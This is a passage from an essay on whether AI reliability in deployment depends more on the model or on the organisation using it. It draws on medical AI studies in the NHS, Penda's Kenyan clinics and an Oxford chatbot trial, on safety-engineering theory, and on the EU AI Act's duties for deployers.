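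The institutional view is much older than language models. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has long argued that safety is a property of a whole system, including its staff and managers, and not of its separate parts. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) illustrates this with a valve in an industrial plant. An engineer can measure the valve's reliability but can't tell from the valve alone whether the plant is safe.

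Parts that each work correctly can still cause an accident together. The landing legs of NASA's Mars Polar Lander gave off a stray signal as they unfolded. The software treated the signal as a touchdown, as designed, and shut down the engines too early, so the spacecraft crashed. The advice to start insulin in the NHS study went wrong in a similar way. The GP's prescription list and the model's medical knowledge were both correct but incomplete.

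Dulac and colleagues also distinguish safety from reliability. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but the specification may be wrong for the situation. gpt-oss-120b was applying standard guidelines when it recommended restarting a frail woman's four heart drugs, so a test that used those guidelines as its answer key would have marked the recommendation correct.

Two older theories disagree about whether organisations can prevent accidents in dangerous systems. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed one of them, normal accident theory, after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He thought accidents were inevitable in systems that combine two properties. Interactive complexity means that a system's parts affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily see. Tight coupling means that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. He thought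 nobody should build a system with both properties if an accident would be catastrophic.

Other researchers studied what they called high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work with few disasters. They attributed this record to a shared commitment to safety, duplicate checks, learning from near misses and giving junior staff authority. On a carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

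Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was too pessimistic, because designers can often simplify a system or loosen its coupling. They also doubt that other organisations can learn much from aircraft carriers. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. A carrier in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather, but a clinic with a full waiting room cannot stop work whenever conditions are poor.

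Duplicate checks also protect less than they seem to. A Lockheed L-1011 airliner lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the same seals off each one. Backups can encourage risk-taking. The people who approved the space shuttle Challenger's last launch were partly relying on a second seal to hold if the first one failed. In the Mississippi lawsuit, two lawyers were responsible for each side's brief, but the local lawyers relied on the lead lawyers to check the citations, and the lead lawyers had not done so.

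### The same argument about AI

In the AI Snake Oil essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this reasoning to AI. Their main example is a phishing email, which asks the reader to click a link. The text looks like any other work email, and the harm comes from the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. Developers therefore can't stop a model from writing phishing emails without stopping it from writing emails at all.

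The essay gives less support to the institutional view than its title suggests. It is mostly about misuse, and it excludes harms from people relying too much on flawed models for legal or medical advice, for which it says "studying models makes sense". Still, its phishing example is similar to a context error, because the right decision depends on a fact the model does not have. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

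McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe how two approaches to safety diverged. Safety engineers traditionally assess a system in the setting where people will use it, such as a self-driving car on particular roads, at particular speeds and in particular weather. McDermid and his colleagues call this downstream safety. Researchers who work on the most advanced models usually study upstream questions, such as whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. A hospital could therefore buy a model that did very well in upstream tests without knowing how well it handles the hospital's own prescriptions.

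Users rarely see the institution's contribution, so it is easy to overlook. At the bank Morgan Stanley, a tool gives financial advisers a meeting summary and a draft email about forty seconds after they finish talking to a client. Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, point out that the tool depends on regulated data pipelines, indexed documents and an oversight group from several disciplines. They argue that a general model moves much of the difficulty of getting accurate answers from the user to the organisation, rather than removing it.

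### The case for the model

The opposing view starts from the fact that no institution can make a poor model reliable. If most of the model's answers are wrong, checking them takes longer than doing the work without it. Good management can even make matters worse. If Penda's red alerts had been bad, its campaign to make officers act on them would have led more officers to follow bad advice.

Human review may also weaken as models improve, because people who see hundreds of good answers stop looking for bad ones. None of the seven cases measured this over several generations of models, but the trials of automation bias make it a reasonable inference. The organisation wouldn't necessarily be worse off. A model that errs in 1% of cases, with a reviewer who catches nothing, lets through fewer errors than a model that errs in 6% of cases with a reviewer who catches 80% of them, which leaves errors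 in 1.2% of cases.

Some studies suggest that people can make a good model's results worse. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments. In one, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and did worse both ways than the AI alone. In the other, doctors diagnosed cases only slightly better with a language model than without one, and still did worse than the model alone. If people are the weaker part of the system, involving them more is unlikely to make it more reliable.

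Better models can also make an organisation's own additions unnecessary. Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT largely on its own collection of financial text, and it did better on financial tasks than general models such as GPT-3. Hasan and colleagues report that GPT-4, which had no such focus on finance, then beat BloombergGPT on specialised financial tasks. An organisation that had spent heavily on adapting an older model might have done better to wait for a newer one.

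This argument is strong when the model has all the relevant facts, but much weaker when someone in the organisation has information the model lacks. GPT-4 could overtake BloombergGPT at answering questions about bonds, but no amount of general training would include what a client had said on the phone that morning.

### The same model, with changes around it

Penda's rollout in early 2025 comes close to a test of the two views, because its officers used GPT-4o throughout while the institution changed. Korom and colleagues found that the tool reduced treatment errors by 4.3% in the first month and by 12.7% after Penda began its campaign. They argue that the main bottleneck in medical AI is now putting models into practice rather than making better ones.

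The error rates alone only weakly support that. A rough calculation from the published margins of error gives the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the tool's true effect had stayed the same as about 7% for treatment and about 18% for diagnosis.

The officers' responses to red alerts are better evidence. After the first month, the share of visits that ended with a red alert in place fell sharply among officers with the tool but not among those without it. Penda ran the software silently for officers without the tool, so if looser alert thresholds had caused the fall, both groups' rates should have dropped. The difference must come mostly from what officers saw and did, but it doesn't show how much the campaign contributed, because Penda had also made the alerts faster and easier to see.

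Officers with the same tool also differed widely. The rate fell from 20% to zero during the rollout for the officer who ranked better than 90% of the others. It fell less for the officer who ranked worse than 90%, and rose again towards the end, perhaps because some officers had stopped paying attention to the tool.

Some officers used to write up visits afterwards, so a warning about a medicine could appear when the patient was already at the pharmacy. A more capable model's warning would have come just as late. Penda coached the officers to write their notes during the visit and wait for the tool's response before sending the patient on.

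Penda's reviews of its twelve patient safety reports give another indication of where the failures lay.

| What happened | Reports |
|---|---|
| The model produced a relevant alert, but the officer did not have the tool | 3 |
| The model produced a relevant alert, but an officer with the tool did not see it or act on it | 3 |
| The officer had the tool, but the model did not suggest a safer alternative | 3 |
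| The notes lacked the necessary details, or the patient left before care was complete | 3 |

A better model would most obviously have helped in the three reports where GPT-4o offered no safer alternative. In these, officers misdiagnosed a child with a peptic ulcer, prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, and missed a positive test for a stomach infection. The breakdown covers only twelve reports, and Penda was judging its own work. It also depends on the model already being fairly good. With a worse model, some of the six relevant alerts would never have appeared, and those reports would count as failures of the model.

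The earlier version of AI Consult, which officers had to open with a button, is a less useful comparison because the later version may have changed the model as well as the way officers used the tool. Obong'o and colleagues describe the earlier version's model as GPT-4, and Penda launched that version three months before OpenAI released GPT-4o.

### Different models in the same setting

In the NHS medication study, by contrast, Normand and colleagues gave four models the same patient records and instructions. The best model's average score was more than double the worst's. The answer key probably favoured the top scorer, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

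Epoch AI's tests of its own work also show a large effect. Anthropic's model improved by 17 points in a month, with no human help in either round. If an organisation can get a similar improvement by changing a software setting, it would be foolish to spend a year training staff to work around the old model.

But in both tests, the researchers removed almost everything an institution might contribute. The models in the NHS study had no drug reference, could not ask questions and had nobody to correct their mistakes before scoring. Differences between models were therefore bound to matter a great deal.

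Even there, the choice of model did not determine the result for a particular patient. For a typical patient, the gap between gpt-oss-120b's best and worst runs was about twice the gap between the best and worst models' averages. A GP practice that ran the winning model only once could easily get a poor review. Comparing several runs might help, and the practice, not the model's developer, decides whether to do that.

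### Why nobody can divide the credit

We can't use these two comparisons to calculate what share of reliability comes from the model and what share from the institution, because they measured different things. Korom and colleagues measured the fall in errors in clinicians' notes, while Normand and colleagues scored a model's advice against an answer key. The results also depend on how much the models or institutions being compared differed. The NHS study included models that were poor at the task, but Penda was a well-run organisation throughout. Comparing Penda with a badly run clinic might have made the institution look far more important.

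A deeper problem would remain even with perfect data. Suppose a weak model makes errors in 10% of cases and a better one in 2%. Suppose also that a hospital can assign a reviewer who catches 80% of errors.

| | Errors with no review | Errors with review |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 10% | 2% |
| Better model | 2% | 0.4% |

Whether the hospital buys the better model or hires the reviewer first, the first change removes 8 percentage points of error and the second removes another 1.6. The error rate ends at 0.4% either way, and neither order gives a more correct account of how much the model and the reviewer each contribute.

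The model and the institution also affect each other. Reviewers may catch a smaller share of a better model's errors because they trust it more, or because the remaining errors are harder to see. The model's error rate depends on the records and instructions that the institution supplies. In the NOHARM tests, the same change to the instructions helped one product and harmed another.

The model's contribution to reliability can be hard to separate from the institution's. Penda's staff wrote a prompt containing a summary of Kenyan guidelines, and GPT-4o used it to produce advice better suited to Kenya. Someone could reasonably credit the improvement to Penda for writing the prompt or to GPT-4o for being able to follow it.

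None of the seven cases included an experiment to measure how the model and the institution affect each other. Researchers would have to run a weaker and a stronger model in the same clinics, each with and without a particular form of support, to see whether the support helped more with one model than with the other.

### Chatbots alone and with members of the public

A University of Oxford trial came closer, because it tested three models both alone and with human users. Between August and October 2024, Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 British adults and gave each of them up to two of ten medical scenarios. Participants had to choose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

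The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they would normally use at home. Most people in the last group used a search engine or a website they trusted, usually the NHS's. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
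| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned a relevant condition in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Participants did far worse than the models they were using. No more than 34.5% of any chatbot group named a relevant condition, and no more than 44.2% chose the right action. People without a chatbot chose the right action about as often, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

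On average, the three models identified relevant conditions about 95% of the time when given the whole scenario, but only about 69% of the time in conversation with participants. The participants' own answers included relevant conditions at most 34.5% of the time. The first drop came largely from participants leaving out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those 16 participants added more symptoms later.

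The second loss is harder to attribute to either the participants or the models. Participants often failed to pick out the right condition, but the models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants' final choices were right 38.7% of the time, only slightly more often than the models' suggestions.

The models also made plain mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave an incomplete American phone number and Australia's emergency number, although the trial took place in Britain. In a real emergency, that error could delay help.

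The trial shows that a model's score when working alone can be a poor guide to how well its users will do. GPT-4o was the best at choosing the right action when working alone, but its users did no better than people without a chatbot. Command R+ was the least likely to name a relevant condition when working alone and the most likely to mention one in conversation, though the differences in conversation are small enough to be due to chance.

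The trial less clearly supports the institutional view, because the participants had no institution to help them. A supporter of better models could reply that the chatbots should have asked more questions. Bean and colleagues note that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter, and that AI systems for the public will need the same skill. All three models are now old, and the newest ones may well be better at interviewing. The participants were paid £2.25 to act out written scenarios, so people with real symptoms might have taken more care or panicked.

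A model can also make mistakes when there is no user to leave out information. Ranji's *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage* describes a study in which Ramaswamy and colleagues gave written cases to ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI designed for health questions. In more than half of the emergencies, it recommended seeking care within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. Its advice was more accurate when the cases included vital signs or test results, which a clinic can supply but a person at home usually can't.

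A hospital that plans to offer patients a chatbot will have to test it with real patients, because simulated ones are not an adequate substitute. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants did, and their scores did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult.

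### What the cases do not have in common

The balance between model and institution also varies with the work.

| Case | Can someone check the answer? | Who has a reason to check? | How soon could harm follow? | Is the context written down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHS medication reviews | Often only by asking the patient or a specialist | The GP, who is responsible for the patient | Days to months | Partly, in coded records |
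| Penda's clinics | Sometimes, by examining or testing the patient | The officer and Penda's managers | Hours to years | Partly, in the officer's notes |
| Summaries of hospital records | Yes, against the record, but slowly | The clinician using the summary | Hours to days | Mostly, in very long records |
| Court filings | Yes, against public law | The opposing lawyers and the judge | Days to months | The law is, but the client's aims may not be |
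| Deloitte's report | The references, yes, but the conclusions less easily | Outside experts, if they happen to read it | Months | Partly |
| Epoch AI's own tasks | Yes, by experienced staff | Colleagues, before publication | Usually slowly, with little damage | Partly, in past work |

A better model should help most when the context is written down and someone can check the answer, because software can retrieve the documents and developers can train models on tasks with checkable answers. Legal citations meet both conditions, which may be why invented cases seem to be getting rarer. When a task depends on unwritten facts, reliability depends much more on the institution, because somebody has to record those facts or tell the model.

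The incentive to check a model's output has little to do with how capable the model is. Deloitte's report had no opponent waiting to read it, and using a better model would not have changed that.

The time between an error and the harm it causes corresponds to Perrow's tight coupling, and an organisation has some control over it. A hospital keeps the coupling loose when a model only drafts orders that a doctor must approve. If the model places orders directly, a dose error can reach the patient before anyone reads it, so the same model with the same error rate would do more harm. Organisations will face this choice more often as they hand whole tasks to AI agents, because much of the time saved comes from removing the pauses in which people could step in.

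### Rules for organisations that use AI

Regulators have begun to put some of the responsibility on the organisations that use AI, not only on its developers. In voluntary guidance published in September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, asked hospitals to set up formal oversight of their AI tools, train staff, monitor how well the tools work after installation and share reports of safety problems.

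The European Union's AI Act goes further and makes such duties law for uses it classes as high-risk. Organisations that use these systems, which the Act calls deployers, must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign people with the necessary competence and authority to oversee it. If deployers control the input data, they must also make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This data duty comes closest to addressing context errors, because it covers information that the developer never sees.

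These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately now have until 2 December 2027, while AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, has until August 2028. The duties have not changed. The requirement to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned, so banks already have to disclose their chatbots to customers, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026).

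A hospital or firm can also take on the heavier duties of a provider without building a model. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, explains that this happens when a deployer puts its own brand on a high-risk system, modifies it substantially or repurposes another company's AI for a high-risk use. The Act lists the triage of emergency patients as high-risk, so a hospital that adapted a general chatbot for triage could become responsible for it much as a manufacturer would be. The high-risk list also covers AI that helps courts and judges, but not most legal research by law firms.

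The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises the postponement for the opposite reason. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are mostly cosmetic, since they delay the requirements without easing them.

There is little evidence yet on whether rules like these make AI more reliable in use. The Act's main duties for deployers have not started to apply, and the American guidance is voluntary. Courts, by contrast, held lawyers responsible for verifying their citations long before AI. Known cases of false citations fell during 2026, but Charlotin, who counts them, attributes most of the fall to better models and tools.

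A rule can also change an organisation's documents more than what its staff do. Dulac and colleagues describe studies in which operators, even in nuclear power plants, modified written procedures to cope with their workload, often for sensible reasons. A hospital could appoint a trained overseer for its AI, as the Act will require, and still give that person 300 answers to check in an afternoon. An inspector could test the oversight by adding known errors to a sample of the answers and counting how many the overseer caught.
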